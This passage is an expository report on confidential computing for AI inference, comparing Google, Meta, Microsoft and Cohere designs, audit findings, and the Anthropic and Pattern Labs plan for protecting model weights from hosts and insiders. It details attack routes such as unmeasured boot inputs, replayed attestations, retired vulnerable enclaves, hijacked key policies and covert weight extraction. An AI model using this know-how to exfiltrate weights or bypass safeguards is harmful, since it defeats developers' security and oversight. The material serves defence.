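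Meta's service runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Unlike Google, Meta has the user's phone check the hardware evidence. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key, a list of the oldest firmware versions it accepts, and a key for verifying entries in a transparency log run by Cloudflare. Before sending anything, the app checks the hardware's signature and confirms that Cloudflare has logged the software's measurement. The phone connects to a coordinating server, the orchestrator, which performs similar checks on the TEEs that run the models.

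This takes the decision away from Meta's servers, but Meta still writes the app that makes it. Meta also acknowledges in a footnote that the log is a simple list kept by a third party. The log does not use a Merkle tree, which would let outsiders detect removed or changed entries, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it intact.

Meta classifies each item it loads into the TEEs as "auditable" or "private". It commits to releasing all binaries to eligible researchers, though it may delay those containing embargoed security fixes by about 90 days. Models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) are private. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, note that outsiders cannot rebuild the virtual machine images from public sources, which makes it difficult to verify the system end to end.

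Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits, which also reviewed Apple's design from its published text, had access to source code and running machines at Meta. They found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Several would have let an attacker read messages while attestation still succeeded. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the most instructive problems.

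The first problem involved environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Meta's virtual machine loaded them from a file after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider could have added a setting that loaded extra code without changing the measurement. That code could then have copied every message to another server. Meta now restricts the characters these settings may contain and rejects dangerous settings.

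A similar problem affected the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables, but the measurement did not cover them. A malicious host could have described a fake device with access to any part of memory, and the virtual machine would have opened its protected memory to that device. Meta's new bootloader checks the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

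The third problem was a missing nonce. An attacker who once stole a TEE's attestation and its connection keys could have reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Each attestation now includes a nonce from the phone.

Hess and colleagues also found that the servers running the models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta now describes a startup check that shuts down the virtual machine if the GPU's evidence is wrong. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons.

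NCC Group (2025) reviewed the message summarization service separately over 115 person-days, and Heise's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in that report. The reviews are good evidence that Meta corrected serious mistakes. They also show how easily a seemingly sound design can fail because of an unmeasured input. Services without a comparable review may well contain similar mistakes.

Meta does not guarantee that the weights stay secret. The white paper lists what the system protects: messages first, then the trusted computing base, the host and the cryptographic keys. The list does not include weights, which Meta mentions only in passing when it writes that NVIDIA's security features help safeguard "any models and user data" on the GPU.

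To keep prompts private, the system protects the integrity of the weights. Cloudflare logs their hash, and the TEE checks it before loading them, so that nobody can secretly replace them. The weights must also be in a format that cannot contain executable code. Hess and colleagues had found the models stored as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Because the public cannot inspect the weights, such a file could have brought hidden code into a system whose other code researchers are allowed to examine.

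The weights get much less protection. Hess and colleagues describe them as proprietary and say Meta shares them with outside reviewers only under confidentiality agreements, but they also report that Meta's engineers have read and write access to models. The host passes model files to the virtual machine through a shared folder, and Meta does not describe encrypting them or requiring attestation before releasing them. Since Meta is its own host, this exposes the weights mainly to its own staff.

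### Microsoft's confidential inferencing on Azure

Microsoft's service runs Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, so the prompt is a recording and the reply is a transcript. Microsoft published a technical account of the service, Russinovich's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (2024), in September 2024. The service was still a preview two years later, according to *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026), a set of conference slides by Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer. Azure's confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, which customers can rent to run their own models, were already generally available.

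The client encrypts a recording using Oblivious HTTP, a protocol Meta and Cohere also use to separate a request's sender from its content. Microsoft's announcement, *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*, explains that Azure's front door and load balancers handle only encrypted data. A gateway inside the confidential virtual machine decrypts the request and passes it to Whisper.

To get the private key that decrypts prompts, the gateway first sends evidence to Microsoft Azure Attestation, a verification service run by Microsoft. If the evidence is acceptable, the gateway receives a token, which it exchanges for the key at a key management service. A key server for model weights would use essentially the same process. A user who wants protection from Microsoft itself needs some way to check the key management service's rules, and Microsoft describes that service as "transparent".

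Microsoft's public repository *Attested OHTTP Server* contains an implementation of the server that handles these encrypted requests. Microsoft also operates a signing ledger, which Russinovich presents as a way for customers and auditors to find out what software Azure's confidential services are running. The service does not appear to have a published outside review comparable to those of Google's and Meta's services.

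OpenAI released Whisper's weights publicly in 2022, so there would be no point in hiding them from the host. Microsoft briefly describes the service as offering encrypted prompts, user anonymity and transparency, and does not mention weights.

Microsoft's claim about protecting weights applies to the virtual machines that customers rent, not to the models that Microsoft itself serves. When Microsoft announced these machines in 2023, Redmondmag's *Azure Confidential AI* (2023) reported that organizations would get assurances about the intellectual property in their AI models and could work with others without exposing the models or data. This would protect a customer's weights from Microsoft as the host.

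The distinction would matter if Microsoft used the Whisper design for one of OpenAI's proprietary models. To keep those weights from Microsoft, OpenAI would have to control the key server's rules, but in the current design Microsoft controls the key service.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Model Vault is a service in which each customer gets dedicated servers running Cohere's models. Cohere launched an encrypted version on 16 September 2026. In Cohere's *Security Model*, it names four parties who could read prompts in an ordinary service:

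- the infrastructure provider, which supplies the machines and the hypervisor;
- the serving and platform layer, the software that loads the model and runs it;
- the model provider, which supplies the weights;
- the service operator, which is Cohere.

The aim is to prevent any of them from reading a prompt or reply in plain text. Cohere is both the model provider and the service operator for its own models.

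Cohere's inference server runs inside the TEE and has to read the prompt to answer it, so the promise in the second item can only mean that nobody gains access to prompts by writing or operating the server software. The promise depends on that software not storing prompts or sending them out.

Cohere's service runs in a confidential virtual machine, for example under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. This trusted execution environment (TEE) generates its own encryption keys and never shares them with Cohere. The customer's software encrypts each request directly to the TEE, so the load balancer and Cohere's operators have access only to ciphertext. Cohere acknowledges remaining risks, including side channels, invasive physical attacks and information leaked by the size and timing of requests.

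Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service run by Intel, compares the TEE's evidence with the expected measurements, and the customer's software checks the result before sending any data. Using an outside company makes verification more independent than it is at Google or Microsoft, although Intel is vouching for its own processors when a vault uses TDX. Cohere also offers an optional Intel service for verifying the attestation service itself.

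Cohere lists itself among the parties that customers do not have to trust. Intel's check alone cannot justify that claim, because Cohere supplies the code being measured. The claim therefore also depends heavily on how much of that code is public.

Cohere says three parts are open source: the pipeline that builds the virtual machine image and registers its measurements, the policy and startup data that control what may run, and the container images that run inside the virtual machine. It also says outsiders can reproduce the build. Some firmware and virtual device components from the hardware makers and the cloud platform remain closed. Attestation can establish which versions of these components are in use, but not what they do.

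Launch coverage suggests that the serving software is not yet fully open source. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere "plans on making the full serving stack" open source, so that auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Yet the serving software, which handles prompts, would normally be in the container images that Cohere already calls open source. Cohere may have published some or all of the images but not all of their source code, or its documentation may describe the intended state of the service. Until the full serving stack is public, customers should treat its openness as a promise.

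Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine starts, or for every request. Cohere's director of serving inference told him that every inference returns an attestation report. Cohere says in its documentation that the customer's software verifies the TEE before sending data. These statements are compatible, but neither specifies how fresh the evidence has to be, and the missing nonce at Meta shows why this matters. No independent review of the encrypted service appears to have come out in the three weeks since its launch.

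Cohere offers no guarantee for model weights. It mentions the model provider only as someone to keep away from prompts. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that GPUs need protection because "prompts, model weights, and intermediate activations" pass through their memory, but it describes the benefit only for prompts and replies.

Cohere has more reason to protect weights than Google or Meta does, because its vaults run on hardware that an outside cloud provider controls. Hiding the weights of some models, such as Command R and Command A, would achieve little, because Cohere has published them for non-commercial use. For any model it keeps private, the TEE should prevent the cloud provider from reading the weights in memory while the model runs. Cohere does not explain how the weights reach the TEE, whether they are encrypted in storage, or who would hold the key.

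### The four services compared

| | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from prompts | Everyone except the user, including Google | Meta, WhatsApp and others, except for web search queries | The host and the servers that relay requests | Infrastructure provider, serving layer, model provider and Cohere |
| Hardware | AMD processors and Google TPUs | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Azure confidential virtual machines with GPUs | TDX or SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs |
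| Who checks the attestation | Google's Borg Prime | The user's phone; the orchestrator for model servers | Microsoft Azure Attestation | Intel Trust Authority; the customer's software checks the result |
| Open to inspection | Hashes of binaries; session library | Binaries, for eligible researchers | Server code for encrypted requests | Build pipeline, policies and container images, according to Cohere; full serving stack promised |
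| Independent review | NCC Group: 11 findings | Trail of Bits: 28 findings; NCC Group: 21 | None apparent | None apparent |
| Are the weights public? | No | No | Yes (Whisper) | Some models |
| Statement about weights | None | Passing mention; integrity checks | Intellectual property claim for rented machines only | Passing mention |

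## Anthropic and Pattern Labs: one design for weights and prompts

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere make detailed promises about prompts and almost none about the weights of the models they serve. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a white paper with a reference design that covers both. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), outlines the system the company was building for its own models. That system lacks one of the protections in the reference design.

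Pattern Labs has since changed its name to Irregular. In its announcement, Irregular describes the paper as expanding on a recommendation that RAND made briefly in its report on securing model weights. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

### Where each secret is in the clear

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat hiding the data and hiding the model as independent goals. A service can pursue one or both, but each needs its own design because prompts and weights take different routes through the system.

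In Anthropic's service, two servers have to work on an unencrypted prompt. The API server receives the request, turns the text into tokens (the word fragments a model works with) and runs most of the logic around the request. The inference server runs the model on accelerators to produce the reply's tokens. Under Anthropic's plan, a request arrives encrypted. The API server decrypts it, processes it, encrypts it again and sends it to the inference server, which handles only the encrypted form until a small trusted program decrypts it for the accelerator. That program encrypts the reply, which returns to the user through the API server.

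Only the inference server needs the weights unencrypted. They can stay encrypted in storage until the trusted program decrypts them, and they never have to leave that program. Anthropic calls this "a simpler story".

A design that secures only the inference server therefore protects the weights while the model is running but leaves prompts exposed at the API server. Anthropic considers the API server's security equally important but does not describe it in the post. Copies of prompts can also remain in other services, each of which needs protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention services that fetch stored documents, cache earlier prompts or draw on outside sources.

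The weights are equally well protected whether prompts are decrypted at the service provider or only inside the TEE, so a company could protect its weights very well without giving users any new privacy.

The requirements for checking the software also differ. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the user's check optional, but they require that the model's owner be able to verify the program that reads the weights and trace where the weights go inside it. They don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that an owner who skips the check has to trust the host, which the system is supposed to keep out, while a user can still rely on the model's owner.

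### The trusted loader

The software that serves a large model has a lot of code and changes often. If all of it had access to unencrypted weights, a mistake in any update could expose them. Anthropic therefore planned to leave most of the inference server untrusted and to put the sensitive work in a small program called the loader. The loader decrypts incoming data, sends it to the accelerator, starts computations there and returns the encrypted results.

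The loader runs in its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor separates from the rest of the inference server. It appears to software on the untrusted side as a "virtual accelerator", a device that takes jobs and returns results. The loader does not depend on the details of any model's architecture, so engineers can change the model or the serving software without changing the loader.

This flexibility also helps the design work across different hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* says Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, each with a different security architecture. It adds that the TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A system that relied on NVIDIA's confidential mode would have covered only part of this hardware.

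An accelerator runs any program it receives, including one that copies the weights into its output. An attacker who controlled the untrusted side could submit such a program and collect the output. To prevent this, the loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure continuous integration server, which builds and tests code automatically. The signature is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

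The loader starts without any secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a TEE's program image is normally not encrypted, so anyone who gets hold of it could reverse-engineer it and find a key inside. The loader therefore has to obtain the key after it starts, by proving what it is.

For that proof, Anthropic planned to use a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what a machine runs as it boots. The TPM keeps a register *r* that ordinary software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. Before each boot stage runs, the previous stage hashes it and the TPM updates the register:

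*r*ₙₑᵥᵥ = H(*r*ₒₗ𝒹 ‖ H(*stage*))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing any stage, or the order of the stages, gives a different final value, and later software cannot restore the expected one. The TPM signs the final value. A key server can then check that the loader has the expected isolation, runs the reviewed code and has debugging switched off. It releases the decryption key only if all three are true.

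Anthropic claims that confidentiality holds in this design "*no matter what the rest of the system does*", as long as the loader runs correctly. That would be a real improvement over an ordinary server, where a break-in anywhere in the serving software could be enough to steal the model. But whether the loader runs correctly also depends on the machine underneath it.

### What the compute providers could still do

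Anthropic could get attestation and a way to switch off debugging from widely supported technology. The encrypted memory of a full TEE was harder to get. In June 2025 Anthropic judged that the features for sharing encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre.

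This is a large exception, because a TEE is meant to keep out the hypervisor and the infrastructure's owner, among others. Someone at a cloud provider who controlled the hypervisor could read the loader's memory, including the weights. An intruder in the data centre with the right equipment might be able to do the same. Anthropic accurately calls the result a trusted virtual machine in the post's title.

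The key server might not detect such an attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a hypervisor flaw could let an attacker forge attestation signatures as well as bypass the isolation. With a forged signature, the attacker could request the key directly from the key server.

As described, the loader would mainly protect the weights from an attacker who broke into Anthropic's serving software. It would not protect them from the host, the adversary most people have in mind when they propose confidential computing for weights. Anthropic urges chip designers to build confidential computing into their accelerators, which would greatly reduce how much of the system must be trusted.

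### Three places for the weight key

A TEE can generate a temporary key for a user's prompt and delete it after the reply, because nobody needs to decrypt that prompt again. Weights need a key that outlasts any individual server, because every new server has to decrypt the same weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common arrangement with two keys. A data key *D* encrypts the weights *W*, and a second key *K*, which stays in the key service, encrypts *D*. Ordinary storage holds Enc(*D*, *W*) and Enc(*K*, *D*). When a TEE starts, it sends Enc(*K*, *D*) to the key service along with its attestation. If the service accepts the attestation, it decrypts *D* and returns Enc(*pk*, *D*), where *pk* is the TEE's temporary public key.

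*K* never leaves the key service, so a thief cannot simply copy it. Access to the weights then requires permission under the service's policy, which makes it very important who can change that policy. The white paper compares three places to run the service.

**The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient choice because some cloud key services can already check a TEE's attestation before they decrypt anything. The developer keeps the key in its own account with the provider that hosts the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic show the danger with an example set on Amazon's cloud:

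1. An attacker takes over the developer's administrator account.
2. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects them.
3. The attacker edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt.
4. The key service obeys the new policy, and the attacker decrypts the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone who may edit the policy can, in practice, decrypt the model. An attacker could gain that power through a stolen access token, a compromised laptop, social engineering or a recruited employee. The encryption would still work as designed, but it would enforce the attacker's version of the policy, so the attacker wouldn't need to break a chip, forge an attestation or read a TEE's memory.

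The cloud provider could bypass the policy without the developer's account, because it has physical and network access to its own key service. This option therefore fails if the developer wants to keep the weights from the provider.

The developer can instead run the key server on its own premises or with a different cloud provider. Taking over the cloud account that hosts the model is then not enough to change the key server's rules. An attacker who breaks into the developer's server, or an employee who administers it, may still be able to change them, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic seem to overstate the protection when they write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the rules.

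The developer also takes on work that the cloud provider would otherwise do. It has to protect the keys and write software that validates attestations correctly, and a mistake in that software could release a key to a malicious program. Requests to the key server now pass through the TEE's host and across an outside network. If the TEE fails to check the key server's certificate, the host can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack.

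The third arrangement puts the key service inside the TEE. The TEE generates the key, which never leaves the protected boundary, so this arrangement needs neither a policy in the cloud account nor an outside connection. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires keys to be isolated in a TEE for SL4 and SL5, which in effect means using this option.

It is also the hardest of the three to operate. Some TEEs based on virtual machines have no protected permanent storage and no way to recreate the same secret after a restart, so the key disappears when the machine stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one TEE running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory, but acknowledge that this adds complications. If that TEE failed, its owner would lose access to the encrypted weights unless another copy of the key existed, and every copy needs the same protection.

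In the post, Anthropic says only that its system has "a keyserver", not which of these places it would use. It was also exploring key servers run by independent parties, who would validate the trusted code themselves. That would help against the administrator attack if one stolen account could no longer change every key server's rules.

Some precautions help wherever the key is kept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the model. This would leave an attacker far less time to request a key.

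The size of the weights also makes them harder to encrypt safely, because many ciphers become unsafe if one key encrypts too much data. AES-GCM, a common choice, can encrypt about 64 gibibytes in a single operation. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies 2 terabytes, so its owner has to split it into at least 30 pieces and must never reuse a nonce under the same key. An owner who re-encrypts the same weights or encrypts several models with one key reaches that key's safe limit sooner.

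Encrypted weights are still worth stealing, because an attacker can keep the file in case someone leaks the key or finds a weakness in the cipher. Training and fine-tuning normally produce unencrypted weights, and those copies are a more immediate risk. The white paper therefore mentions destroying them or training inside a TEE.

### Auditing and rebuilding the program

The program inside the TEE can read everything it decrypts, so each party whose secrets it handles needs assurance that it does not send them elsewhere. If the system protects only weights, it is mainly the model's owner who needs this assurance. If the program also handles prompts, users and the service provider need it too.

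Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose two ways to make the source code available. Under the first, the model's owner and the service provider share ownership of the code and both can audit it, but users still have to trust them. Under the second, the code is open source and anyone can audit it.

The running program may have been built from code other than the reviewed source, so reviewing the source is not enough. An attacker who controls the build environment can insert code that copies the weights. The company that builds the program could also tamper with it deliberately, since a model owner could add a hidden function that reveals users' prompts and a service provider could add one that reveals the weights.

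Reproducible builds address this problem by letting every party build the program and compare the result with the published one. Every step has to be reproducible: compiling the code, assembling the container that holds it, and packaging the container for the TEE or signing its measurements.

If a build is not reproducible, experts can use specialized tools to compare the compiled program with its source. The parties can also use a program from an outside or open-source project that has already gone through one of these checks, provided the assurances about it are genuine.

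The tools and libraries used in a build must also be trustworthy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk by Aumasson and Merino, who showed that the build tools for SGX, an earlier Intel TEE, came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced them with malicious versions. The white paper recommends starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the program needs.

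In its post, Anthropic says its own engineers review the code and its own build server signs it. This is a sensible way to protect Anthropic's weights from outsiders, but it gives users no way to check the code themselves. Anthropic does not say in the post that it will publish the loader's source or make its builds reproducible. The independent key servers it was exploring would provide some outside verification, since their operators would also validate the code.

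### Retired versions that still get the key

Fixing a bug in the loader does not protect the weights if the key server still accepts the old version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the resulting attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (BYOVE), where "enclave" means a TEE.

Suppose version 1 of a loader has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside it. The developer replaces it with version 2 on every server but forgets to remove version 1 from the key server's list. An attacker who has kept a copy of version 1 starts it on genuine hardware. Its attestation is accurate and its measurement is on the list, so the key server releases the key. The attacker then uses the old flaw to read the weights.

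The weights are therefore only as safe as the weakest program the key server will accept, even if no production server has run that program for years. The developer has to remove each version's access when retiring it, especially if the reason is a security flaw. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to keep an old release available in case an update fails.

Key rotation does not fully solve the problem either. If the attacker has already copied the weights encrypted under the old key, re-encrypting them under a new key protects only the new copy. The key server must also stop releasing the old key.

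### Egress limits at the loader

Attestation establishes which program started, but that program may still have an undiscovered flaw. As a second barrier, Anthropic considered adding an extra limit at the loader on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the servers that hold unencrypted weights.

Anthropic already used such limits elsewhere, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) controls. The company introduced this stricter standard with Claude Opus 4 and described it in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A large model's weights take up terabytes, far more than a written reply, so a limit can slow a theft considerably while allowing ordinary replies through. The delay also gives staff more time to notice an unusual transfer.

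A limit enforced close to the loader could keep working after an attacker had taken over the rest of the inference server. Anthropic did not specify exactly where the limit would be enforced. If the loader's own code enforced it, an attacker who took over the loader might be able to turn it off.

Anthropic also considered making the loader refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous uses, had signed the request. An attacker inside Anthropic's network who can send requests straight to the inference server could skip the usual safeguards and use the model without stealing the weights. The signature check would make that harder. Anthropic presented both ideas as measures it might need as models became more capable.

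### Whether the system is in production

As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced that confidential inference is in production. In June 2025 the company wrote that it was "working on a system based on this design", but that the work was at an early stage and it was too soon to predict specific designs or features.

Later documents suggest that at least the broadest version remained a research question. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's security and safety targets, shows that in February 2026 one candidate project was a study of whether it could feasibly adopt confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. By 2 April Anthropic had chosen two other projects: a small-scale imitation of its main workflows under extreme security, and a method for proving that an output came from a particular set of weights.

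Anthropic's lists of existing protections do not mention the loader. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls on weight security, including egress limits, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hardware security keys, but confidential computing is not among them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the next edition, gives essentially the same ten. These lists are only weak evidence that the loader is not in use, because Anthropic does not present them as complete and withholds some security details from the public.

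They do fit what Anthropic says about the limits of its security. Its ASL-3 protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with capabilities such as new chains of unknown software flaws. In February the company wrote that defending against these adversaries would take more investment than it had yet made.

Anthropic's job postings from 2026 show that related work continued. One was for an engineer to build a system that checks attestations and uses the results to decide whether production workloads may run. Another listed building and hardening "confidential computing solutions such as TDX and SEV" among the duties. Both describe work to be done, so they do not show that any of it protects Claude's weights today.

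In the October update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from the expected weights, and that it now signs all of its internal token traffic. This helps detect a swapped or altered model but does not prevent anyone from copying the real one. Anthropic also planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. It mentions this plan in connection with air-gapped operations, which cut machines off from outside networks, but does not say whether the systems would use TEEs.

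The same update adds goals for physical data centre security and platform security, because Anthropic is building its own data centres and running more software directly on physical machines. On that infrastructure, the loader's trust in the host would mean trust in Anthropic's own employees and contractors.

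## Keeping weights from the developer's own staff

A TEE can stop a developer's data-centre staff from accessing a running program's memory, but other staff write that program, build and sign it, run the key server, and handle the weights before encryption. An insider in any of these roles could obtain the weights without breaking the TEE.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its product documentation, excludes several of these cases. The technology protects against people with privileged access to the infrastructure, but not against a malicious virtual machine image supplied by the model's provider or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

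### The engineer who writes the code

An engineer working on the program inside the TEE could add a few lines that copy the weights into its output, and the altered program would pass attestation once its measurement was on the approved list.

Such code can look harmless. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes two examples, each of which would let an engineer copy the whole model. The first is a function that returns a single weight by its position, which an engineer can call for every position in turn. The second runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) and returns the score. An engineer could presumably write a formula whose score is one of the weights.

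The usual control is a second reviewer. From SL3 upward, RAND wants at least two people to approve every change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them by forcing a submission or editing the files directly. It also wants the code to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little outside software as possible, so that reviewers have a realistic chance of understanding it. Two colleagues can still collude, and a reviewer can miss a planted bug.

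Limiting output provides some protection when review fails. RAND suggests letting trusted researchers run arbitrary code on the weights if the server returns very little data. Each researcher might get 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts having such a quota. A thief who needs *S* gigabytes and controls *n* accounts, each with a monthly quota of *q* gigabytes, would need *S*/(*nq*) months.

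A thief who copies only four bits of each weight can reduce a 1-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight to 250 gigabytes, and RAND warns that four-bit versions of models still perform decently. One insider would need almost 21 years to take that much, while all 50 accounts together would need five months. RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

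### The engineer who builds and signs it

A build server administrator can add weight-stealing code after the review, and someone who controls the signing key can sign a program that nobody reviewed.

Reproducible builds expose this kind of tampering if the insider cannot alter both builds, as an administrator who controls both build servers could. An outside auditor who compiles the source on separate machines would get a hash that differs from the tampered build's. The key server could then accept only measurements that both the developer and the auditor have signed.

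Publishing the source would let anyone repeat the check. For a small loader like the one Anthropic planned, publication should reveal little that is secret, since the loader contains no keys and does not depend on the model's architecture. The programs that the loader sends to the accelerator are harder to publish because they change more often and may reveal the architecture or the techniques that make the model fast. A developer is more likely to show those programs to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement than to the public.

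### The administrator of the key server

An administrator can bypass the code by adding a malicious program to the key server's list of approved programs or by giving a personal account permission to decrypt. Requiring several people to approve each change prevents an administrator from doing this alone, as long as no administrator can switch the requirement off.

If the key is generated inside the TEE, no administrator holds it, but an insider who can get a malicious update approved has similar power. New servers also need the key, so a running TEE has to send it to them after checking their attestation. Its code contains the rule for which programs may receive the key, and a malicious update approved under that rule would receive it. A rule that accepted only the current version would prevent this, but the developer could then never fix a bug without losing the key.

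An independent key server, the option Anthropic was exploring, lets another organization decide whether to release the keys. An insider would then have to deceive or recruit someone there. That organization would need enough expertise to judge the code, since approving whatever the developer sent would add very little protection.

The developer might also hesitate to give an outsider the whole key, because an outsider who obtained the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. Splitting the key between them avoids this. A TEE generates the data key *D* and a random number *K*₁ of the same length, then computes *K*₂ = *D* ⊕ *K*₁, where ⊕ gives 1 at each position where the two numbers' bits differ and 0 where they match. The developer's server keeps *K*₁ and the outside server keeps *K*₂. Neither share reveals anything about *D* on its own. When a new TEE starts, each server checks the TEE's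 attestation and sends its share, and the TEE recovers *D* as *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂. Anthropic did not specify whether it would split keys this way.

A related scheme uses three servers and needs any two of them, so one can fail without locking the developer out. If an attacker has an independent chance *p* of compromising each server, the chance of compromising at least two is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.03 percent when *p* is 1 percent. The chances would not be independent if one company's staff ran all three servers through one login system, and the chance of compromising at least two could then be close to 1 percent.

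### The researcher with a checkpoint

During training, the servers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the weights that let a run resume after a failure. Researchers later load the weights to fine-tune the model, test it or study how it works internally. A TEE for inference does not protect these copies.

RAND's SL3 measures would block much of this route with ordinary access control. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make further copies. Up to 100 people may run arbitrary code under an output limit, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy.

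For fine-tuning, RAND proposes an interface that lets a researcher train a model without reading its weights. The researcher submits numerical inputs and gets back the outputs of the model's final layer. A second function accepts gradients for that layer (numbers indicating how the outputs should change) and returns the gradients for the inputs. RAND acknowledges that much existing software, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, gives users full access to the weights, so adopting the interface would mean replacing tools that researchers use every day.

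The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some argued that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

Confidential computing was one of only two subjects on which RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among its experts. It first appears at SL4, with the qualification "when available", because RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for production use on GPUs.

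*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* summarizes RAND's three conditions for a TEE at SL4:

- The TEE has to include protection against physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored nowhere else, has to encrypt the weights.
- The TEE may run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns its response. It must have no way to output the weights, the key or any intermediate values.

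These conditions address three of the four routes, at least in principle. Keeping the key in the TEE prevents an administrator from releasing it by editing a policy, and the third condition restricts what engineers can put in the program. The requirement for physical protection also matters for insiders, because some work in the data centre. RAND noted that GPUs did not yet meet this requirement, citing NVIDIA's H100 documentation. The conditions do not address the fourth route, because they describe a TEE that runs a finished model.

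To protect earlier copies of the weights, RAND recommends other SL4 measures, including isolated storage and hardware-enforced limits on output. SL4 no longer relies on software alone at critical points. It also calls for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other three fail.

SL5 raises the number of layers to eight and adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which forbids any other way to retrieve a key. This would prevent an insider from abusing a recovery procedure, but a hardware failure could then destroy the only means of decrypting a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a developer would want several TEEs to hold the key at once.

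In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later guide, explains TEEs in general and lists commercial products but doesn't link them to SL4 or SL5.

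### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further into training and research. It is a version 0.1 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

Its central idea is the "Weight Enclave", which is an isolated network in a single building, not a TEE as the name might suggest. Every system that needs direct access to the weights must be inside one, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability research. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. These rules cover the checkpoints that RAND's conditions for a TEE leave out.

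Two people must authorize operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a secret between the two people. They also want hardware to cap how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. This cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers legitimately need.

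The draft requires each accelerator to block the host from accessing its memory, keep its own keys, and attest to other accelerators without relying on the host. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs don't meet these requirements because they depend on a TEE on the processor for memory isolation and for checking code. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks.

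Current chips are also vulnerable to composition attacks, in which a patient insider could combine individually authorized operations to get a result that nobody authorized. For instance, one program might move a block of memory and another might write that block to the output. Reviewers who looked at the two programs separately could reasonably approve both.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences. The first is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the accelerator's firmware attests to the sequence of tasks and the CPU is left out of the trusted computing base. The second is for the developer to merge small accelerator programs into larger ones and verify that they can't leak the weights, alone or in any combination. The second approach avoids waiting for chip makers but makes the software more complicated.

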